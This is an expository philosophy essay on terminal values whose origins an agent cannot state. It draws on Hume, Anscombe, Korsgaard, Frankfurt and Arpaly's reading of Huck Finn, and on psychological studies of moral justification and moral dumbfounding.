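# Whether agents can hold terminal values whose origins they cannot articulate

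## What does it mean to value something for its own sake?

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, and not for what it brings about. Friendship, knowledge and the life of one's child are common examples. Philosophers more often speak of "final value", and many use "intrinsic value" for the same thing. Most adults can easily name some of their terminal values but find it harder to say where those values came from, since temperament, upbringing and evolution all helped to form them and left little record to consult. This raises the questions of whether an agent can hold a terminal value without being able to state its origin or purpose, and whether anyone should trust such a value. Both questions depend on what it means to value something for its own sake.

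Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) describes someone who pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then takes them out again when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The keys and the drive had instrumental value, because the person wanted them only as a means to something else and stopped wanting them once they no longer led to it. The pleasure of eating chocolate had terminal value, or at least nothing further along the chain explains why the person wanted it. David Hume argued that every such chain has to end in something wanted for its own sake.

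Ordinary language blurs the difference, because "I want to give my sister penicillin" and "I want to save my sister's life" use the same verb. Nor is it quite right to say that people want terminal values regardless of the consequences. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would not save her, and yet he surely values her life for its own sake. Yudkowsky gets round this with a simple model from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. The model has a list of possible outcomes, a list of available actions, a utility function *U* that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a probability *P*(*o* | *a*) of each outcome *o* given each action *a*. The expected utility of an action is then

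$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} U(o) \times P(o \mid a)$$

and the agent picks the action for which this sum is highest. Suppose that "sister lives" has a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0, and that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9, withholding it has 0.3, and so the brother gives it.

Terminal values are in *U*. Penicillin is not in *U*, and it matters only because of the probabilities. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, though what he ultimately cares about would not have changed. The black hole is not a problem either, because "sister lives and the Earth is destroyed" is just another outcome, to which *U* assigns a very low number.

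The bare model contains no instrumental values, since actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear when the agent represents the intermediate steps. If some state B tends to lead to C however B came about, a planner who wants C can save effort by aiming at B and then working out how to reach it. On this view, an instrumental value is a shortcut in a calculation, and a sensible agent drops it when B would not lead to C. For example, someone who needs to get into a car will usually aim to open the door, but would not tear it off with a steam shovel.

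The model assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions, which also helps answer the old argument that everyone is selfish. If a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, a philosopher might insist that she did it for the sense of importance she attached to the decision. Some state of her mind must have caused her to act, but the outcome to which she assigned high utility was her son being alive.

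The model takes *U* as given and leaves out how an agent acquired it. Two agents with the same *U* and the same beliefs will choose alike, even if one acquired its values through long reflection and the other through a head injury. Yudkowsky doubts that human minds keep the two kinds of value as separate as the model does, and adds that "we probably don't even store the whole history of how values got there."

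### Where value lies and how people value

The usual contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value conflates two distinctions, as Korsgaard (1996) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983. One distinction concerns where a thing's value lies. An intrinsically good thing has its value in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets its value from another source. The other distinction concerns how people value things, either as ends (finally) or as means (instrumentally).

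Suppose a woman keeps her grandmother's watch. It is special to her only because it belonged to her grandmother, and she would not care about an identical watch from a shop. Any value the watch has is therefore extrinsic, because it depends on something outside the watch. Yet she does not seem to use it for anything, and many philosophers would say that she values it for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) defends the view that something can have extrinsic value and still be valued for its own sake. Its examples are a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and a wilderness untouched by humans, which its admirers would still value if they could never go there.

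They also find Korsgaard's talk of a "source" of value confused, because the word can mean either the features that make a thing good or whatever makes those features important. In chess, a move is legal because of the position on the board, but the conventions that make it legal lie outside the game. Similarly, human preferences might give an object value without being what people value about it. Someone who acts for the object's own sake appeals to its features rather than to her own preference.

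Not everyone accepts that things like heirlooms can have final value. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, considers the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. If the pen is valuable because of what it helped bring about, it owes its value to the value of something else, which a thing with final value does not. Tucker concludes that the pen has only sentimental value. One could extend this argument from the pen's value to people's attitudes. Perhaps the woman does not value the watch for its own sake if she values it only because she valued her grandmother, though whether that follows depends on what "for its own sake" means.

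People can value a thing in a way that doesn't match the value it has. Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) gives the examples of a miser who values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it buys, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although it has no value at all. Conversely, penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone valued it. Saying that someone has a terminal value therefore describes how that person values a thing and leaves open whether the thing deserves to be valued that way. Out of respect for tradition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) still uses "intrinsic" for what Korsgaard calls "final".

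### What valuing consists in

Philosophers disagree about the attitude itself. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, brings together the main proposals:

- David Lewis identified valuing with a second-order desire: to value something is to desire to desire it. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, goes on to define a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.
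- Michael Smith held that to value something is to believe it valuable, which in turn is to believe that one has a normative reason, a reason that really counts in its favour.
- For T. M. Scanlon, people value something when they see themselves as having reasons to feel positively about it and to treat it accordingly.
- Scheffler (2024) describes valuing as a complex of several things: a belief that the item is valuable, a susceptibility to various emotions about it, a disposition to regard those emotions as deserved, and a disposition to treat certain facts about the item as reasons for action.
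- Gerald Gaus held that a person values something for its own sake if and only if the person has a positive "dispositional emotion" towards it, that is, a standing readiness to feel in certain ways.

Believing that something is valuable is probably not enough for valuing it. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, imagines a music lover who has studied death metal, has gone to several concerts and judges it to be good music, but decides that the headaches are not worth it. She believes the music is valuable but does not value it. Cases like this favour an account such as Scheffler's, which requires feeling and motivation as well as belief. However, none of the five accounts requires the valuer to know how the valuing began. On these accounts, whether someone values a thing depends on what they now want, believe, feel or count as a reason.

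Most of them also leave open how valuing a thing for its own sake differs from valuing it for the sake of something else. Tenen gives counterexamples to several simple tests. Two of these tests require that the person value the thing unconditionally and that its value not derive from anything else. Heirlooms fail both. The woman would lose interest in the watch if it turned out to have belonged to a stranger, and her reasons for treasuring it derive from her love for her grandmother. One could agree with Tucker that people don't value heirlooms for their own sake, but Tenen wants a definition that does not decide this dispute in advance. A weaker test requires only that the person not value the thing on condition that it is useful. Tenen objects that this excludes a racing cyclist who loves a bicycle for its sleek, aerodynamic design, which also makes it fast.

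Gaus's emotional test counts too many things as valued for their own sake. A driver whose car breaks down just after a repair may scowl at it and slam the hood, even though the car is only transport and the family has another one. Grief wrongly excludes pleasure, a standard example of something people value for its own sake, since nobody grieves when a pleasant sensation fades, but it seems more promising as a test because people may grieve for a lost heirloom and do not grieve for a mere tool. Things valued for their own sake need not be irreplaceable either, since one pleasure can replace another just like it. Conversely, some irreplaceable things matter only for the sake of something else. In one of Tenen's cases, Candace has lost a ring that her partner's grandmother gave to her partner. No other ring could replace it, even though she cares about it only because it makes her partner happy.

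Tenen proposes distinguishing valuing a thing for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of something else by the reasons behind people's responses, since people protect, seek out and admire things they value in either way. When they value a thing for the sake of something else, they are disposed to see reasons for these responses because they want it to help cause that other thing or to form part of it, as sugar forms part of a cake. When they value a thing for its own sake, at least some of the reasons they are disposed to see do not depend on such a desire. Candace sees reason to search for the ring only because of what it does for her partner. The woman with the watch may enjoy being reminded of her grandmother, but she also sees reason to look after it because it was her grandmother's.

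Tenen holds that valuing something for the sake of something else requires both a desire and a reason. A window shopper may long to use something in the display without taking this as a reason to buy it. A student may judge that an evening in the library would be best, but have no wish to go and head to a birthday party instead. Neither values the thing in question for its use. People need only be disposed to have the desire and see the reason, so they can value the wiring in their refrigerator without ever thinking about it, provided they would want to repair it if it failed.

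This account defines final valuing mostly by what the valuer's reasons are not. One objection is that a person in love wants to spend time with the beloved, and so seems always to want the beloved to contribute to something, the time together. Tenen replies that some of the lover's reasons must be who the beloved is, and accepts that anyone without such reasons does not love the person for their own sake. That seems a reasonable concession. A more serious restriction is that the agent must be able to take something as a reason, which is a reflective act. Tenen therefore allows animals and very young children only an early, incomplete form of valuing. Gaus's account requires emotion rather than reflection, so more creatures would presumably qualify. Neither account rules out terminal values in an adult who can give reasons for treasuring something but has no idea how they came to treasure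 it.

### Four meanings of "why"

"Why do you value this?" can be a request for at least four different things:

- **The cause:** what brought the valuing about. This is the value's origin.
- **The function:** what useful effect explains why the valuing arose or persists, whether or not the person knows of it.
- **The justification:** what counts in favour of valuing the thing.
- **The valued feature:** what it is about the thing that the person values.

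What causes people to value a thing is easy to confuse with what they value about it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concede that a wish for some connection with Diana may help to explain, causally, why people value her dress. It does not follow that they value the dress as a means to that connection. The feature they value is that it was hers. People can be even less aware of the function their values serve. Evolution shaped human values in ways that served reproduction, as JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek note in *Terminal Value*, but people value friendship and curiosity without having reproductive success as their goal.

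The cause of an action or desire may also fail to justify it. Parfit (2001) describes someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief. The belief motivates the jump, but there is no good reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and the jumper hasn't noticed, there is a good reason not to jump, but it can't motivate someone who is unaware of it. Naming what one values about something doesn't justify valuing it either. A miser can say exactly what he loves about his money, and he is still a fool to love it for its own sake. How far reason can criticise such basic desires remains unsettled. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects the answer he gave thirty years earlier and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

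Suppose someone asks the woman with the watch all four questions. She knows that she values it as the watch her grandmother wore every day. She can justify this by saying that her grandmother brought her up and that it is right to honour people who have loved us. When asked what caused the attachment, she says it began when she inherited the watch, but it actually began when she was four and held the watch through a long night in a hospital, which she has forgotten. Suppose also that the function of such attachments, and the reason they persist in families, is that they keep relatives in touch who later help one another. She has never considered this. Her brother might remember the hospital and have a theory about families, yet not see what there is to treasure in an old watch.

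So a person who "cannot say why" she values something may be unable to explain only the cause and the function, and may have a good deal to say about the rest. The cause is still relevant, though. Several philosophers whose work Zhang discusses argue that people sometimes acquire values in a way that prevents them from evaluating those values or how they acquired them, and that such values are not really their own. A person could be in that situation without being able to tell.

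An agent may also be unable to state a value's origin for two different reasons. The woman does not know where her attachment came from, because she has no memory of the hospital and no other access to it. Someone else might know and lack the words. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that a person can know how a clarinet sounds and be unable to say it, and people may know the atmosphere of a childhood home, and what it did to them, in much the same way. Both people have values with an opaque origin, meaning one that the agent cannot correctly state even on reflection. But given several accounts of how the value arose, the person with wordless knowledge should be able to pick out the true one and object to the others, whereas the woman can only judge which sounds likely. In practice the two cases may be hard to tell apart, because a plausible false story can also produce a feeling of recognition.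 It may take an independent witness, such as the brother who remembers the hospital, to distinguish them.

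## Must an agent know why it values something in order to value it?

Anyone asked repeatedly why they want something will eventually run out of reasons. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He may also want health because his work depends on it, and want the work for the money and the money for the pleasure it buys. Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that.

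### Hume's regress

Hume's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who wants one thing only for the sake of another must also want the other thing. If we cared nothing for an end, we would care nothing for the means to it.
2. Whatever people want, they want either for the sake of something further or on its own account.
3. A chain of things that someone wants for the sake of something further cannot go on forever.
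4. So every such chain ends in something the person wants on its own account.

Hume does not discuss circular chains. A man might exercise for his health and want health only so that he can exercise. The first premise seems to deal with this case, because each want depends on the other and nothing explains why he has both rather than neither. The argument does not show that all chains have the same end. In Hume's own example, both of the exerciser's chains end in pleasure or pain, but Hume then says that virtue is an end too, desirable "without fee and reward."

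Hume also draws a stronger conclusion, that our ultimate ends owe nothing to reason and appeal only to sentiment. The regress alone does not establish this, because a rationalist could accept all four steps and hold that the chain ends in something reason recognises as good. Hume has other arguments against the rationalist, including that reason discovers only facts and relations, and that wrongness is neither. He argues that a sapling that overtops and kills its parent tree stands in the same relations to it as Nero did to the mother he murdered, yet nobody blames the sapling. A rationalist would probably answer that the relations differ because Nero knew what he was doing and the sapling did not.

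The man who cannot say why he hates pain has no further end to offer, but his hatred may still have a cause. A physiologist could describe the nerves involved, and a biologist could explain why animals that avoid injury leave more offspring. Hume traced our tastes to "the internal frame and constitution of animals" and, beyond that, to the God who made them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he also recognised some instincts of unknown origin, including the bodily appetites and the desire that good should come to those we love.

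A man who hates pain would not gain a further reason to hate it by learning what caused him to hate it. Knowing the cause of a terminal value also does not make the value instrumental. Someone may know that she loves the sea because of the summers she spent on her grandfather's boat, and still love it for its own sake.

Hume put no limit on what a chain of reasons could end in. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. Many philosophers have rejected this, holding that a person must understand something about what they want in order to want it at all.

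### Seeing some good in it

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe suggests telling someone "I want a saucer of mud." Asked what for, the speaker should reply that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. A listener who took this seriously would try to find out what was desirable about the mud, such as whether it was a symbol of something, was delightful, or gave the speaker something to call his own. If the speaker rejected every such suggestion, it would be hard to understand what his "wanting" amounted to.

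Anscombe concludes that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good." Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, points out that this allows only one kind of mistake. Someone may want a tonic because he wrongly believes it is healthy, but the feature he believes it has must really be a form of good, as health is. The general idea that people act only for what seems good to them is called "the guise of the good." Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, traces versions of it from Plato through Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant to Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

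Anscombe agrees with Hume that questions about why someone wants something come to an end. If a man says he wants some mud because it is pleasant to sit in, nobody needs to ask why he wants something pleasant. Unlike Hume, she holds that only certain answers can end the questions. None of these answers has to mention the value's origin. The man could want the mud for its rich river smell without remembering the riverbank where he acquired the taste. If he said instead that a hypnotist had told him to want mud, the listener would know the cause of his desire but not what he saw in it.

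In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who turns on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and the habit serves no other purpose. Quinn denies that such a disposition gives the man any reason to turn on radios. The man sees nothing good in turning them on, and he still wouldn't if a neurologist found a lesion responsible and explained it to him in detail.

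Radioman is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in their being on. Whether he wants them on depends on what desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. By that standard, he does want them on. A post on the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018) compares him with Radiowoman, who behaves exactly as he does but to whom a playing radio seems good. The prospect draws her, and she feels satisfied when the sound comes on. On an evaluative theory of desire, only Radiowoman wants the radios on, while Radioman is merely disposed to turn them on.

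Radiowoman might not satisfy Anscombe, because she may be unable to say what is good about a radio playing in an empty house, beyond the fact that it seems good to her. Yet it would be strange to deny that she values it, since she looks forward to it and enjoys it. Anscombe's stricter demand, that the feature be a recognisable form of good, looks more like a condition for other people to make sense of her than for her to value anything.

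Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good, in roughly the way that a face can look like Mikhail Gorbachev's. People recognise faces without being able to list the features they go by, and they might also see something as good without being able to say why.

A standard objection to theories of this kind is that rats seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, yet they do not seem to represent anything as good. If rats can desire things without representing them as good, it is unclear why people could not. A defender could reply that rats desire things but do not value them. This reply gives up the claim that all desire involves representing something as good, but keeps the claim for valuing.

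### Surviving reflection

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) argues that a desire gives a person a reason to act only if she endorses it on reflection, even if its object seems good. An animal goes after what it wants unless a stronger desire interferes, but a person can step back from a desire and wonder whether to act on it. Korsgaard accordingly says that "reason" means "reflective success." To decide what to endorse, the person has to consult her sense of who she is, for example as somebody's friend or as a citizen, and ultimately as a human being.

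The woman who treasures her grandmother's watch could pass Korsgaard's test. She can ask herself whether to go on looking after it, decide that a loving granddaughter would, and endorse the attachment, all while being wrong about when it began. The test therefore does not require knowledge of a value's origin. Such knowledge could still matter once a person has it, because people reflect with whatever information they have. If her brother told her about the night in the hospital, she would have one more thing to consider.

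Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just watch the person's beliefs and actions without endorsing or rejecting them. Korsgaard can reply that someone who has to act cannot remain a spectator. This seems right about action but less convincing about valuing. A man may notice that he still misses his former wife and have no view about whether he should, yet it would be odd to tell him that he does not really care about her.

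### Love without prior reasons

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people can love something without first seeing anything good in it. His *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000) begins with a man who can save only one of two drowning people, his wife or a stranger. Bernard Williams had said that if the man looks for a principle that permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many." Frankfurt thinks that even "it's my wife" is a thought too many, and that the man should simply jump in. He also thinks the marriage is irrelevant, since the man might detest his wife, and she might have tried to murder him. What matters is whether he loves her, because if he does, her danger already gives him a reason to save her.

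Frankfurt does not think that the love itself has to rest on a reason. He loved his children before he knew much about them, and he does not believe they are better than other children whom he loves less. He suspects that he would love them even if they turned out to be "ferociously wicked". In his view, his children are precious to him because he loves them, and love in general is "the originating source of terminal value." This reverses the common view that we love things because we see their value.

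Frankfurt (2009) says in *The Reasons of Love* that various natural causes may bring love about in ways we understand poorly. He presumes that natural selection explains why parents tend to love their children and why people love being alive. A parent who has never heard of natural selection does not love their child any less, so Frankfurt's theory allows terminal values whose origins the agent cannot explain.

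Frankfurt's lover differs from Radioman, although neither began by seeing something good. For Frankfurt, love is a lasting arrangement of the will that shapes a person's plans and priorities, so it gives the lover many reasons to do other things, even though the lover may have no reasons for loving. Radioman's disposition, which he has no reasons for, doesn't give him reasons to do anything.

This also brings Frankfurt closer to Anscombe than he first appears. A mother driving to a pharmacy at midnight can explain, if asked, that her daughter has a fever and the medicine will bring it down. That answer would satisfy Anscombe's listener. The mother sees some good in what she is doing for her daughter, even if she didn't come to love her because of any good she saw in her. Tenen's account of final valuing likewise requires the mother to see reasons for protecting and helping her daughter, but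 not reasons for having come to love her.

But Frankfurt's definition may be too broad. Troy Jollimore imagines a man who feels such involuntary, disinterested concern for a 1959 Mickey Mantle baseball card, which is nearly as baffling as wanting a saucer of mud. In real life, we would suspect that the man is obsessed with the card's rarity or worships Mantle, and so does see something in it. A parent, too, might say that she loves her daughter because the girl is hers, which is a reason of sorts, though not a merit of the child. Frankfurt may therefore be wrong that love can do without reasons. But these objections concern what the lover sees in the beloved, and they give us no reason to think the lover must know how the love came about.

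### Reasons a person cannot state

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn runs away from an abusive home and travels down the river on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and paddles off to do it. But when he meets two slave hunters, he cannot go through with it. He tells them the man on the raft is white, and afterwards despises himself for being weak.

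Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, argues that Huck deserves credit for not turning Jim in. During their time on the raft, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim is a person just like him, though he never stops to think about them. These perceptions make him reluctant to betray Jim. So he acts for a good moral reason, without knowing that it is a good reason or even that he is acting on it. Jonathan Bennett had earlier read the episode as mere sympathy overcoming Huck's morality. On Arpaly's reading, Huck's response to Jim is itself moral, and his explicit principles are mistaken.

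Arpaly treats concern as an intrinsic desire, which makes Huck's concern a terminal value. She denies that a person must be conscious of such a concern or endorse it. In one of her examples, Lisa may care deeply about Todd while believing that she should not, or without realising that she cares. If Lisa rejects the attachment on reflection, Korsgaard could say that it gives her no reason to act, but it would be hard to say that she does not value Todd. Reflective endorsement therefore seems a better test of whether a value should have authority over a person than of whether the person holds that value.

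What a person feels, what they notice and how much it takes to stop them from acting are imperfect signs of how much they care. Arpaly compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record moments of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he blamed on fatigue and stress and easily suppressed. Suppose that, tired one evening, he let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany for the same reason that Huck protected Jim. Both would have acted well and against their own judgment. Arpaly gives Goebbels almost no credit, because his compassion was shallow and his racism deep. This difference between him and Huck does not depend on how well either could explain himself.

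Huck's case is the reverse of the woman with the watch, who can justify her attachment but is wrong about how it began. He could probably give a fair account of how he became attached to Jim on the raft, but he cannot say what justifies protecting Jim.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, disputes that Huck is as unaware as Arpaly believes. He compares her Huck to people with blindsight, who respond to objects without any apparent awareness of seeing them, but thinks Twain's Huck is better described as confused. For a reading tour that began in 1895, Twain added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong."

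Holton also considers an argument by Zoë Johnson King that moral blindsight is impossible. She argues that if Huck has no idea he is doing the right thing, he does it only by accident, and nobody earns moral credit by accident. Holton's counterexample is riding a bicycle. To turn, a cyclist first steers briefly in the opposite direction. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they have learned to do it reliably, so they don't do it by accident.

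Holton doubts, however, that Huck is like the cyclist. Steering the wrong way happens too fast to notice, whereas Huck notices what he does for Jim and knows that they trust each other, which should make him suspect that protecting Jim is somehow good. Self-deception is also an unlikely explanation, because people usually deceive themselves to look better, and Huck thinks worse of himself. Holton concludes that moral blindsight is possible but surprising, and that each supposed case needs its own explanation.

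Arpaly says that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. Holton replies that readers admire Huck after many pages about his friendship with Jim, and may not feel the same about an altered version of him. Holton's position seems stronger, but the confused Huck he describes still cannot explain why protecting Jim is right. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* discusses how someone like Huck could appreciate a moral reason implicitly. Huck might feel Jim's humanity as a pull towards protecting him, without believing that it is a moral reason.

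Twain remembered something similar from his childhood in Missouri. When he was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly, and the slave died within the hour. Twain believed the man had a right to kill his slave, but it seemed "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain." He wrote this about fifty years later, when he understood why it was wrong, so his memory may not be exact. But if he remembered correctly, the boy was aware of his moral response and lacked only the explanation. This is much more familiar than moral blindsight, and it is enough to show that someone can care about something without being able to say why it matters.

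### Having a value and keeping it

Aristotle and Plato both thought that people can get things right before they understand them, and that understanding is still worth having. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the student of ethics starts from "the that" and may not need "the because" to begin. A well-brought-up child learns that it is good to share fairly, and can come to enjoy fairness for its own sake, long before he can explain why it is good. Aristotle did not think this was full virtue, which also requires practical wisdom. He compares a good natural disposition without understanding to a strong body without sight, which falls heavily when it moves. The understanding he has in mind is of what makes an action good, which a pupil could lack even if he remembered every detail of his upbringing.

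Plato's *Meno* deals with opinions rather than values. Socrates says that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers just as well as a man who knows the way. When Meno wonders why anyone should then value knowledge more, Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to run away unless someone tied them down. A true opinion is useful for as long as a person holds it, but he is likely to lose it unless he works out why it is true. Earlier in the dialogue, a slave boy with no training reaches the right answer to a geometrical problem. Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that he will have knowledge only after someone has questioned him about the same things many times and in many ways.

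One could say something similar about values. A woman who cares about honesty but cannot say what is good about it may behave exactly like one who can, for as long as she goes on caring. On this view, people can have a value without being able to say why it is good, but being able to say why helps them keep it. The cases of the parent, Huck and the young Twain are evidence only for the first claim.

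Whether being able to explain a value helps people keep it depends on what threatens it. Huck cannot answer the argument that Jim is Miss Watson's property, so he sets out to betray his friend. If he had been able to say that Jim is a person and that nobody can own a person, he might never have set out. Fatigue and temptation are different threats, and resisting them may depend more on how deeply someone cares than on how well they can explain it.

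Frankfurt thinks that our final ends are stable only so far as we have confidence in our own will. In his view, sharp conflicts among the things we love, rather than a lack of arguments, undermine that confidence. A parent who goes on loving a wicked child has a very stable value, and showing that the child does not deserve this love may not weaken it at all. Such stability is not always welcome, since someone devoted to a cruel cause could have it too.

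Having an explanation for why one values something can even make the value less stable. Suppose two people love the same wilderness, and one has decided it is precious because no human has ever touched it. If archaeologists find that people farmed there a thousand years ago, he may care about it less, while the other, who never settled on a reason, cares as much as before. Whether his change is an improvement depends on whether the place was worth loving because it was untouched.

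Plato's remedy is to work out why an opinion is true, which is different from remembering how one came by it. A traveller may remember that a shepherd told him which road leads to Larissa and still let a confident stranger change his mind. The memory will help him keep his opinion only if he has some reason to trust the shepherd, such as knowing that the man drives his flock to Larissa every week.

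## How well can people explain their own moral judgments?

Huck Finn is fictional, and Twain was describing something he had seen fifty years earlier. To find out how often ordinary people are in a similar position, psychologists have asked volunteers to judge or choose something and then explain why. How well the volunteers do depends a great deal on what they have to explain.

### Using a principle and stating it

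A researcher who doesn't know which principle someone is using cannot tell whether the person has stated it. Cushman, Young and Hauser, in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), dealt with this problem by writing pairs of scenarios that differ in only one respect. If people reliably judge the two scenarios differently, they must be responding to that respect, whatever they say about it. The pairs tested three principles:

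- **The action principle:** harm caused by doing something is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
- **The intention principle:** harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect.
- **The contact principle:** harm caused by touching the victim is worse than the same harm caused without touching them.

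In one pair of scenarios, a boxcar is rolling towards five people on a railway track. Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of it, and the collision will slow the boxcar and save the five. Dennis can pull a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man off a footbridge onto that track, where the boxcar will hit him. Both men pull a lever, touch nobody and sacrifice one person to save five. But Evan needs the boxcar to hit the man, whereas Dennis's plan would work just as well if the man rolled clear. On a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory", participants rated Dennis's action half a point more permissible on average.

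The experiment had 18 such pairs, six for each principle, and 332 people completed it online. In 17 of the pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction. In the other, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The researchers then showed participants some of the pairs they had judged in line with a principle and asked them to justify the difference, which produced 526 usable justifications. The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the scenarios that could account for the person's judgments, even if it was not the one they had in mind.

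| Content of the justification | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that accounts for the judgments | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A principle that does not account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Doubt about how to justify the judgments | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denial that the scenarios differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| A slip, or facts not in the scenario | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Some justifications fall into more than one row. The figures in the second row are less reliable, because the two coders agreed on 89% of cases but would have agreed on almost as many by chance. Even so, the first two columns differ greatly. Most people could say that they judged actions more harshly than omissions, but fewer than a third could explain why they had judged someone like Evan more harshly than someone like Dennis.

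Some participants said they must have clicked the wrong button. Cushman and colleagues point out that real slips should be equally common for all three principles, especially as some scenarios, including Evan's, appeared in pairs for more than one principle. But participants gave explanations of this kind for 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged, and for only 5% of the action pairs. The researchers conclude that some were confabulations, or sincere but false explanations of one's own judgment or choice. On these figures, though, genuine slips and misreadings could still account for more than half of these explanations.

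Many people could state the contact principle but were reluctant to endorse it. One participant admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Someone who had consciously applied a principle would be unlikely to disown it a few minutes later, so these participants probably judged first and worked out the principle when they saw the scenarios side by side. The people who stated the action principle may have done the same. The method can therefore show that people find a principle hard to state, but not that anyone consciously reasoned from one.

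*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), from the same laboratory, studied the intention principle in a larger sample. It examined 597 people who thought it permissible for a passenger to turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, but not for a bystander to shove a heavy man off a bridge to stop it. The researchers set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story. Of the other 330 people, 70% could not give an adequate justification. Only 41% of those who had read some moral philosophy gave one, compared with 27% of the rest. A second pair of scenarios, which differed only in whether the death was a means or a side effect, yielded just 23 usable justifications, of which three were adequate.

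Hauser and colleagues set aside answers that added assumptions to the story, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train. The story rules this out, but someone who believes it has a good reason to forbid the shove. If everyone in the excluded group had a reason of this kind, the share of people without an adequate justification would fall from 70% to about 39%. The researchers suspect, however, that people invented the assumptions because they could not account for their judgments. Psychologists have had a similar argument about a more famous experiment.

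### Moral dumbfounding

In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues wrote up a study of 30 people but never published it in a journal. One of the stories they used was about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to make love while travelling in France. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that brings them closer. An interviewer asked each participant whether this was OK and argued with those who said no. If a participant mentioned birth defects, for instance, the interviewer could reply that the couple had used two kinds of contraception.

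Only 20% of participants said at first that it was OK, and by the end this had risen to 32%. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding", which they defined as the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons. Haidt took it as evidence that moral judgments usually come from quick feelings, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

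In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that the participants did have reasons, but the interviewer refused to accept them. In their three experiments, people tended not to believe that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed. People who held such reasons could still be led to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding, which they later took back. After the researchers accounted for each person's beliefs about harm and about what is normally acceptable, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. Only 14 participants had no supporting reason, and just 3 of them disapproved of what Julie and Mark did.

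Some dumbfounded participants may have had a reason but said they had none because it did not fit the question. Once an interviewer has insisted that nobody was harmed, it may seem rude or slow-witted to keep talking about harm. The interview also treated harm as the only thing that could make the act wrong, but a participant might think that incest is wrong in itself or that Julie and Mark were reckless. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying a judgment of someone's character than when justifying a judgment of a harmless but offensive act.

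People may also have a reason that they cannot put into words, as Arpaly believes Huck did. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) draw on years of fieldwork in Madagascar, where people say that incest makes crops fail and canoes overturn but cannot satisfactorily explain how. Astuti and Bloch suggest that people sense a threat to the whole system of kinship on which their society rests. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, a reply to their article, doubts that so sweeping an intuition is needed to explain why people are stumped. It would be hard to settle this by asking the villagers, since they cannot state the supposed reason.

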